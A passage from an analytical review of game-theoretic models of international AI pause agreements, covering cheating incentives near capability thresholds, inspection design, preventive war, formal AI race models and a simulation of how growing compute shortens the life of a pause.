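Uncertainty about the threshold will also shrink as AI advances. Suppose both governments start with a best estimate that the threshold is 12 months away, with a standard deviation of 12 months, and then new tests cut the standard deviation to 2 months. The tests could show that the threshold is close or that it is years away. Based on the governments' earlier beliefs, there is about a 31% chance that the new estimate is below six months.

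With a prize of 5, neither government has reason to cheat before the tests, but there is a 31% chance that both will afterwards. With a prize of 9, both have reason to cheat before the tests, but afterwards they do in only 35% of cases. Better information can therefore lead governments to break an agreement they would otherwise have kept. It can also remove their reason to cheat, provided the agreement has lasted until the tests.

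In both cases, learning brings back the sharp jump that uncertainty had flattened. Some governments will find that they have almost no chance of cheating successfully, and others that they are almost certain to succeed. If the tests are public, evenly matched rivals will discover this at the same time, and each will know that the other is tempted too.

### Short terms and tolerance for mistakes

The parties could sign an agreement for a limited time and then renegotiate. Fearon notes that some international regimes include regular renegotiation, and cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos on why states want it. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos treats limited duration as a kind of insurance. States that can't foresee who will gain most from an agreement are more willing to sign if they can adjust it later.

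A short term should also speed up the first round of bargaining. In Fearon's model, states settle faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited time, because they have less to gain from holding out. Rivals that would argue for years about a permanent cap on AI training might agree fairly quickly on a one-year cap.

But each renewal reopens the bargaining when the parties know more about who is ahead. A party that discovers it is close to the threshold can wait for the agreement to expire and then race openly, without having to cheat. To guard against this, an agreement could require a party to give notice before it leaves. The notice period should be at least as long as the other parties' response time, which is six months in the worked example.

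An expiry date also gives the parties a known last round, which could make the agreement unravel early unless they expect to renew it.

Another design choice is how strictly to punish violations. In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argue that trade treaties can benefit from weak enforcement. Governments can't predict when domestic pressure will push them to break a rule, so a treaty that collapses after any breach might not last long, and cautious governments might not sign it.

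Tolerance also helps when inspectors make mistakes. Suppose inspectors check an AI agreement every month and wrongly report a violation 2% of the time. If one report ends the agreement, it has only a 48% chance of lasting three years even if everybody complies. If ending it takes two reports in a row, the chance rises to about 99%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

But waiting for a second report adds a month to the response time. If a cheat expects to reach the threshold in 12 months, with a standard deviation of two months, the extra month raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. If it expects to take six months, with the same uncertainty, the chance rises from 50% to 69%. Because waiting adds more risk closer to the threshold, the rules should become stricter as AI advances, which is hard to arrange if nobody knows how far away the threshold is. With a standard deviation of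 12 months, the extra month adds about three percentage points at either distance.

The parties could also avoid enforcement problems by agreeing to very little. As Fearon reports, Downs, Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states choose to cooperate only as deeply as they expect to be able to enforce. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they signed a narrower ban that still allowed underground tests, and each side could easily see if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere.

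If companies comply for two years with an early AI agreement whose cap barely affects their plans, we learn little about whether they would comply with a strict cap near the threshold. The agreement could still be useful if the parties use the time to build the inspection system that a stricter one would need.

### Secrets and disagreements

The examples above assume that both sides have the same estimate of the breakout time. In practice, one side may know more. A company can test its own systems every day and may discover that they can do most of its research while its rivals still think that point is a year away.

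Suppose the rivals put A's breakout time at 12 months, give or take two. They think A would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it cheated, so they see no reason to worry. But A knows it needs only three months, which makes its real chance about 93%. It can't reassure its rivals by saying it is far from the threshold, because a government about to cheat would say so too. When the uncertainty is shared, the parties can at least see when the agreement is in danger and try to change its terms, but when only A knows its breakout time, its rivals don't get that warning.

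Inspections could reveal how far each side has got, but they could also reveal secrets that help a rival catch up. The Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the 1950s partly because it expected the United States to use them for spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied this, Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody could stop inspectors from spying once they were let in.

Two governments may also see the same evidence and disagree about what it means. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. In a crisis, both sides might even believe they would probably win a war.

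Leaders may also be surer of their estimates than the evidence allows. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty about an opponent's military strength promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. Schub expects unjustified certainty to be most common when leaders have no combat experience, or when the people who run a country's diplomacy don't help make the estimates.

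The worked example shows how such overconfidence could affect an AI agreement. Suppose a government's best estimate is that the threshold is three months away. The evidence supports a standard deviation of 12 months, but its advisers report 2. With a prize of 3.5, the government expects to gain 0.33 from cheating, when the correct expected result is a loss of 0.50, so it breaks an agreement it should have kept. Far from the threshold, the same mistake can help preserve the agreement. With a prize of 9 and a best estimate of 12 months, an overconfident government sees no chance of success and complies, although cheating had a positive expected gain.

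### When a rival might attack

A party that fears being overtaken might attack preventively instead of cheating, especially if power shifts too fast for bargaining (Powell's condition). If the shift comes from a rival's deliberate effort rather than ordinary economic growth, what each side can observe becomes very important.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can invest in military power and an adversary that can attack to prevent it. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment may go undetected, the state may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

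A simple calculation shows how this can happen. An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a state that can pay a cost c to attack, or wait and risk a much larger loss V. It attacks if the probability of that loss is above c/V. Suppose that an attack would cost B 20 and stop A for certain, while a successful violation by A would cost B 100. B then attacks if it thinks the chance that A is cheating is above 20%. (These numbers are invented too.)

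Suppose B initially believes there is a 10% chance that A is cheating. B's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80% of cases where A is cheating and 20% of cases where A is complying. After an alarm, the chance that A is cheating rises to 31%, so B attacks, but more than two-thirds of these attacks hit a rival that kept the agreement. If the alarm rates improve to 95% when A is cheating and 5% when A is complying, B attacks about half as often, and about one-third of the attacks are still mistaken. A complying A then faces a 5% chance of attack instead of 20%.

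False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to comply if it might be attacked even when it does.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state developing nuclear weapons over time while a rival gets imperfect information about its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the rival waits until success seems imminent before attacking. The timing of both the programme's advances and the rival's discoveries is random, so the weapon sometimes arrives as a surprise, and the rival sometimes attacks a programme that was further from success than it seemed.

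In this model, war can happen only before the state has the weapon, because afterwards the observer offers terms that the state prefers to fighting. An AI threshold could be worse for the observer, because a country with a decisive advantage could take whatever it wanted, while a few nuclear weapons only let a country demand better terms. The observer would therefore have more reason to attack before the other country reached the threshold.

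Better intelligence, like sabotage and missile defence, may discourage one country from seeking the bomb while encouraging another, according to *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the theory.

Bas and Coe also find that the observer and the state with the programme are most likely to make a deal early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when the observer believes that the programme is close to success. Deals are unlikely in between. A late deal has stronger enforcement, because the observer would respond to a violation with immediate conflict instead of sanctions, but it also has to be more generous. If the state expects a generous late offer, it will refuse an early one and keep working on the programme.

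A country that expects its rivals to offer more once it is close to the threshold has a reason to wait, even if it would accept the early terms as a final offer. This is a serious problem for people who hope to sign an AI agreement well before the threshold. A nonproliferation deal restrains one state while an AI pause would restrain both, so the comparison isn't exact. Two states that each wait for better terms could reach the threshold together without any agreement.

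### Reassuring a rival that is unsure

*Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, examines how the United States could avoid a preventive attack by persuading its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It concludes that persuading them would be hard if they were sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage.

A public promise would work only if breaking it hurt the United States more than domination could benefit it. A gesture of goodwill would prove little even if it required a large sacrifice, because an aggressive government would have even more reason to make one as a way to delay resistance until nobody could stop it. Rivals might also trust the current president but fear a successor, or fear that the prospect of so much power would change a leader's aims.

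Real rivals, though, can't be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that these doubts make reassurance much easier. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 20% chance that the United States will then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 5%, so the rival won't attack if it would do so only at a risk above 10%.

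Now suppose that AI progress removes the technical doubts. The risk rises from 5% to 20% and the rival attacks, although its view of American intentions hasn't changed. It could previously tolerate a 40% chance that the United States was hostile, but now it can tolerate only 10%. The United States would have to do much more to reassure its rival, just as American promises became harder to believe.

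The paper adds that a decisive advantage might be temporary. If rivals expect to catch up within a few years, a promise has to hold only until they do.

*Hedging for Better Bets* gives more reason to expect reassurance to work during large power shifts. In its model, the declining state doesn't know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. It adopts limited containment, which falls short of war and gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake cooperation. Cooperative behaviour is then better evidence of good intentions and can prevent a war even when power shifts a lot. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows the two sides' goals are incompatible.

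The size of the prize probably explains why the two papers differ. A hostile state that hopes for a somewhat better position may not find it worthwhile to hide its hostility for years while its rival contains it. If it hopes for permanent domination, it may be willing to hide its hostility for as long as necessary. With AI, containment such as export controls on chips could still help by delaying the rising state, but it would be less useful as a test of that state's intentions.

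Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that a preventive war over AI is likely yet. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and air strikes on data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think states might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if it became evident that the rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

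As long as governments treat superintelligence as science fiction, they have little reason to attack each other over it or to agree to burdensome limits. Evidence that made them seriously consider a pause would also make them seriously consider an attack. They will have time to negotiate if the evidence arrives slowly, but if it arrives in the middle of an intelligence explosion, they may have only months or weeks, and it will be too late to set up inspections.

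## Formal models of AI races: when rivals stop, slow down or sprint

Most formal models of AI races don't include an agreement. They describe when rivals would hold back purely out of self-interest, which indicates what an agreement would have to add. If each side wants to stop once the other does, an agreement mainly has to set when to stop and let each side verify that the other has stopped. It also needs penalties if each side wants to race regardless of what the other does.

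### Stopping when the risk outgrows the reward

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Both firms face a shared risk of disaster, whose hazard rate depends on how far the leading firm has got and drops to zero once both have stopped. This is equivalent to a disaster threshold at an unknown level of technology, which the leading firm might cross at any step.

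A firm keeps going as long as the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress exceeds the hazard rate. Suppose another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profit by 3%. The firm continues if that month carries a 2% chance of disaster and stops if the chance is 4%. Neither the size of the profit nor the discount rate matters, because the gain and the loss are both shares of the value of all future profit.

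How much a firm gains from progress depends on its rival's position, so the model has two stopping levels, a ceiling and a floor. A firm would stop at the ceiling if its rival had just stopped there too, and at the floor if its rival had never started. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier always ends up between these two levels.

The gap between the bounds can be large. In one version of the model, the firms compete for market share, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially. Under one of the paper's parameter sets, firms that always split the market evenly stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. If market share depends moderately on who is ahead, they stop somewhere between 0.43 and 0.8, so rivalry can make them accept a hazard rate more than two and a half times as high.

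In this model, a more dangerous technology makes firms stop earlier, but only because stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then care about how fast the risk is growing, not how high it is. A high but steady risk makes them race for longer, because they have less future profit to protect.

### Slow news and low trust

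The ceiling holds only if each firm can see the other stop. If firms learn this only after a delay, the race can go on forever, because the firm that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to disaster until its rival notices.

Faster news rules out the endless race, but each firm still wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gains a small lead. It can build that lead only while its rival's stop goes unnoticed, and every extra month of joint racing hurts both firms, so neither waits long to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once news is fast enough, the frontier's average overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the news delay.

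One of their illustrations starts with two firms that have already reached the ceiling. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.74. If we treat the model's unit of time as a year, the endless race becomes possible only when news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. These firms are unusually keen to stop because they face a 63% chance of disaster in every year of racing, so the result doesn't mean that slow inspections are good enough in practice.

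The firms may also doubt each other's sanity. Suppose each thinks there is some chance that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. There are then three zones of trust:

- When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (every pair of strategies that neither would change alone).
- When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects.
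- When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever, and doubling the odds that a rival is rational cuts the maximum chance of this to a quarter.

With an average news delay of two years, the middle zone in the illustration covers a chance of about 9% to 17% that the rival is rational. The range is this low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

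Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. For example, when a firm thinks its rival has an 8% chance of being rational, both firms can stop at an agreed moment if detection takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, both can again stop.

This happens because firms can either stop together or have one stop first. When they plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep racing for a while to check that the other really has stopped, and fast news means a firm loses little by checking. A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice and follow, and fast news makes that bet better. As news speeds up, plans to stop together can fail before news is fast enough for stopping first to work. In the illustration, though, this affects only firms that see a chance of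 between about 7% and 12% that their rival is rational. At higher levels of trust, better inspection never hurts.

### Keeping pace with safety research

A real AI pause would be reversible. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling no longer holds in that case, because the threat to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. Their second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows for this by letting two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it whenever they like. A safety level, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety level. Above it, the hazard rate depends on how far the firm is ahead of the safety level.

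The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace", meaning that they advance only as fast as the safety level. What they do depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The model has two cutoffs for the hazard rate:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

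Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no reason to cooperate. Between the cutoffs, both would rather pace together, but a firm that slows down alone just loses its lead, so racing and pacing are both stable. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so pacing is stable but permanent racing no longer is.

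The table applies the model to a simple case. The growth and discount rates come from one of the paper's illustrations, and the unit of time is ten years. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, firms discount the future by 30% a year, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the safety level. With these values, the cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year.

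| Hazard rate above the safety level | Stable behaviour | Longest wait for safety to catch up that tied firms accept | Longest time a firm can hide new capability without ruining pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Racing | None | None |
| 6% a year | Racing or pacing | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 9% a year | Racing or pacing | 15 months | 6 years |
| 12% a year | Pacing | 22 months | No limit |

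The third column concerns equally capable firms that are already above the safety level. Even if they pause, their existing systems stay dangerous until safety research catches up. When the firms are only slightly above the safety level, the wait for a safe future is short, so they pause. When they are far above it, a pause would mean years of lost growth and continued danger, so they race. The firms could therefore be unwilling to pause by the time the risk has become the best reason to do so.

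The last column concerns progress that a firm's rival can't yet see. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time before release, and that during this time the model earns nothing and the rival doesn't know about it. A firm that secretly speeds up can use this delay to build a lead. The rival can respond by racing too, but it can't catch up because both firms are then moving at full speed. A longer delay allows a bigger permanent lead, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

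The model makes restraint look harder by assuming that firms lose only their profits in a disaster and don't care about harm to anyone else. But it also makes restraint look easier by assuming that safety research continues at the same speed during a pause. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing argue that alignment research depends on having advanced models to study and work with. If that is right, a pause would also slow the rise in the safety level, and tied firms would have to wait longer for it to catch up.

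### Leaders and laggards

States are rarely level. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a laggard that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. Racing improves a side's chance of winning but carries the 15% risk of catastrophe mentioned earlier if that side wins. The model measures the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1. Depending on that cost and on the gap between the two sides, they end up in one of four "worlds":

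- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.

The next table shows the boundaries calculated from the paper's formulas for a winner-take-all contest in which luck plays a small part. The first column gives the leader's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

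| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 65% | Below 2.4 | 2.4 to 5.9 | Never | Above 5.9 |
| 80% | Below 2.9 | Never | 2.9 to 3.1 | Above 3.1 |
| 95% | Never | Never | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

As the gap between two states widens, the leader is less tempted to sprint because it has less reason to take risks, but the laggard is more tempted. Roussel and colleagues' claim that the temptation peaks when the states are neck and neck, much as firms in patent races compete hardest when they are nearly level, therefore holds only for the leader. A level rival will keep a mutual pause if the loss from a catastrophe would be 1.6 times the value of winning, while a laggard with a 5% chance of winning will keep it only if the loss would be 3.9 times that value. It is hardest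 to keep both sides from sprinting when the leader is somewhat ahead, with around an 80% chance of winning, because the laggard is then desperate enough to race and the leader's lead is too small for it to hold back in response.

Technological uncertainty widens the range in which a pause is rational. If we double the model's uncertainty for level rivals, the cost below which they are in Preemption falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the cost at which Safe Harmony begins falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Racing gives a small head start, which is worth less when luck matters more. A smaller prize has a similar effect. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, level rivals are in Preemption only when the cost is below 0.8.

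This variable measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always builds it. Uncertainty about the distance to a threshold is a separate factor, and it can make cheating more attractive when the prize is large.

A side that "pauses" in this model can still win, so the choice is really between careful and careless development. Each side chooses only once, so the model can't show whether a pause would become harder to keep as superintelligence got closer. The paper suggests that in a longer game, states would pause until extra safety was worth less to them than getting ahead of their rival.

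### A prize that could arrive at any time

Two other models include both a large prize for finishing first and repeated decisions. Abraham and colleagues, who work at the American research organisation RAND, start with a single choice between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

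(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust problem when c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, accelerating alone is worth an extra 2, so a shared cost above 2 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

In the longer version, AGI arrives with a fixed probability each round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose the shared cost is 1. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both keep the normal pace, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. After any breach, both accelerate permanently. With these invented numbers, the countries keep the normal pace if the chance of AGI in the next round is below 50% and accelerate if it is higher. The closer AGI seems, the fewer rounds of good returns a country gives up by cheating and the greater its chance at the prize.

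This matches the jump in temptation near a known threshold, but the model shows it only by comparing worlds with different chances of AGI. Within each world, that chance is fixed, and accelerating doesn't make AGI arrive sooner. Abraham and colleagues leave a changing probability to future work.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing to reach an unknown threshold. The states make discoveries at random, and each new discovery has the same chance of turning out to be "transformative AI". The first state to reach it receives a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

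Under the deal in this model, only the laggard gives up research. In return, the leader shares its older discoveries and keeps the gap between them constant. The leader will reach transformative AI first, but the laggard gets useful technology at no cost, and both suffer fewer accidents.

When ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, the deal may work only at certain gaps between leader and laggard. In the paper's example, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, because it could easily overtake. At a gap of two, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing, because it no longer fears losing. High stakes can also help produce a deal. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, no gap works, because the leader has too little to fear even from a close rival.

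Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology sometimes works when paying the laggard in cash would not. If the leader pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race. The deal can hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided that transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents are likely or severe.

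In this model, every discovery has the same chance of being the decisive one, so no state ever learns that it is close. A state's temptation to break the deal depends on the gap between the rivals, not on how advanced AI has become. A threshold that arrives without warning therefore does not by itself create a moment when temptation peaks.

### What rivals know about each other

The models differ on whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Roussel and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), knowing too much about a rival's progress makes an AI disaster more likely. They suspect the same is true in their own model, and that states unsure of the gap between them would be more willing to pause. A state that knows it is only slightly behind can tell that cutting corners might put it ahead.

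*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite it as an example of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, information mostly helps. Stafford and Trager attribute the difference to whether the sides choose once or repeatedly. A side that chooses only once can use information about its rival to decide whether to take a risk, but it can't reward or punish anyone. In repeated choices, the sides need information to respond to each other, and the threat of a response can keep them to a deal.

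An AI agreement would be a repeated game, which favours openness about whether each side is complying. The case for revealing exactly how far each side has progressed is weaker, because a party that learns it is close to an advantage threshold may want to leave the agreement.

### Which models can show a jump

The models make very different assumptions about what a lead is worth, and this largely determines what they can say about thresholds.

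| Model | Value of being ahead | What happens as AI advances |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Profit rises smoothly | Growing risk eventually outweighs the gain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Profit rises smoothly | Tied firms stop wanting a pause once they are too far above the safety level |
| Roussel and colleagues | One prize | Nothing, because each side chooses once |
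| Abraham and colleagues | One prize, plus returns on the way | Nothing, because the chance of AGI is fixed |
| Stafford and Trager | One prize, plus returns on the way | The gap may change, but the prize never looks closer |

None of these models represents rivals approaching an advantage threshold they can see. The RAND model comes closest, because it has a sudden prize and we can vary how soon it is likely to come. The two models with smooth profits can't produce a sudden jump, so they are not evidence against one. *Racing to Ruin* rules one out by assuming that the gain from further progress always falls relative to the risk when the rival's technology is held fixed.

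Adding a known threshold to its stopping rule shows how much this matters. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a month and ordinary progress isn't worth that risk, so a firm should stop. Now suppose that reaching the threshold would triple the firm's profit, and that its rival has stopped. If the threshold is 24 months away, the firm has a 30% chance of getting there without a disaster. Sprinting is then worth 0.9 times as much as stopping, so the firm still stops. If the threshold is 12 months away, the chance is 55%, and sprinting is worth 1.65 times as much as stopping. Sprinting becomes the better choice when the threshold is less than about 22 months away. (This ignores discounting and any profit from ordinary progress.) A firm that would have stopped early on could therefore do better by sprinting later, even though the monthly risk hasn't changed.

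Game theory can't settle whether AI offers such a prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They also point out that a race needs a finishing line. Countries compete over economic growth, but there is no "GDP race" because nobody wins for good. If AI brings no decisive advantage, a country that falls behind may catch up later, so losing is much less frightening. Models with smooth profits would then describe the competition fairly well.

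The usual reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give, is that an intelligence explosion could end the race by turning a small lead into a decisive one. The lead would have to become decisive before rivals could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or start an intelligence explosion of their own.

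## A calibrated simulation: how a pause becomes harder to keep as computing power grows

During a pause, AI may stop improving while companies keep building data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how this affects an agreement by combining a simulation of AI progress with a small game about whether two countries would keep a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents the result as a test for proposals such as Plan A, a detailed scenario for a five-year pause by the United States and China. In the main example, the countries agree to pause for three years, but the pause stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, even though both have complied and neither's AI has improved.

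### Why a six-month lag takes a year to close

The simulation measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of building AI systems, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. The first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because better AI speeds up research and computing power keeps growing.

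Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much computing power. The speed of research therefore doubles once a year.

The pause begins when the leader is at 0. The follower is six months behind and progresses by doing its own research and by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap narrows, because there is less left to learn.

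If only the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six. A simplified version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, shows why. If G is the gap and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. Suppose diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, so u is 4. At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in six months. But it slows to 60% of that speed by the halfway point and to 20% near the end, so closing the gap takes about 12 months.

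Gan chose these figures to match the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The 81% therefore follows from a forecasting group's judgments, and nobody has measured it. In the simplified version, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

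Now suppose both countries stop but keep adding chips. If the follower breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance, its research would start twice as fast, and it would need only 8.61 months. After two years, its research would start four times as fast, and it would need 5.74 months. Catch-up time falls by about half, rather than three-quarters, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

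A system that takes ten months to detect and respond to a violation would be fast enough on the first day of this pause but too slow a year later.

### The agreement game

In the game, each country either pauses or secretly advances. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

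| Outcome for a country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 80% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both pause | 90% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without inspections, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspections are in place, inspectors find a secret programme at a hazard rate of m per month. If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that country only 0.6.

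"In time" means within a window of w months. For a follower that cheats, the window is its catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart, which Gan sets at zero in the main example. The chance of staying hidden throughout the window is exp(−mw), so the gain from defection is

2.2exp(−mw) − 1.5

This is zero when mw equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the inspection intensity required.

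Inspections also cost money, and each country pays 27m for them. Since mutual restraint is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement is possible only if this limit is at least as high as the monitoring that deterrence requires:

0.383/w ≤ 0.0556

This gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If cheating can succeed in less time than that, the inspections needed to deter it cost more than the agreement is worth.

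| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer racing, which is worth 1.0, to paying for the inspections.

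The monitoring in this table is quite weak. On the first day, inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding a secret programme in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheat gains 0.7 by succeeding and loses 1.5 if caught, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent everything the agreement was worth to them on monitoring, inspectors would have only a 49% chance of catching the follower in time. A government that wanted security might not be satisfied with a rival that merely had no good reason to cheat, and might reject the deal from the start.

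### Temptation without visible progress

In the earlier worked example, cheating became more tempting as AI approached a threshold. In Gan's simulation, AI capabilities stay fixed, so the gap between the countries and their distance from every point on the capability scale stay the same. Inspectors would have to count chips to see the danger growing, because tests of each side's best models would show no change.

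The temptation also rises gradually. If the countries kept monitoring at the level that just deters cheating on the first day, the gain from defection would rise from zero to 0.17 after one year and 0.33 after two. The gain doesn't jump as it does near a known threshold, and power doesn't shift fast enough to meet Powell's condition. The agreement still ends at a definite point, because the cost of deterrence eventually exceeds the benefit of cooperation.

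Catch-up time falls because of a compute overhang. The AI Futures Project also expects this overhang to be more of a problem for international agreements than for domestic rules. If the countries stopped both adding chips and improving their models, catch-up time would stop falling. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

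### What makes the agreement last longer or shorter

Gan changes the assumptions one at a time. The date depends heavily on some of them and hardly at all on others.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
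| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |
| The leader would get 45% of control in a race | 25.7 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement survives for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the three-year pause is due to end.

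Uneven prospects can make the agreement end sooner or later. After the first day, the follower has a shorter window than the leader, so how long the agreement lasts depends mainly on how tempted the follower is to cheat. If it expects only 45% of control, both from a race and from the pause, successful cheating becomes more attractive by comparison, and the follower becomes less willing to pay for inspections. If it expects 55%, both effects reverse and the agreement lasts longer.

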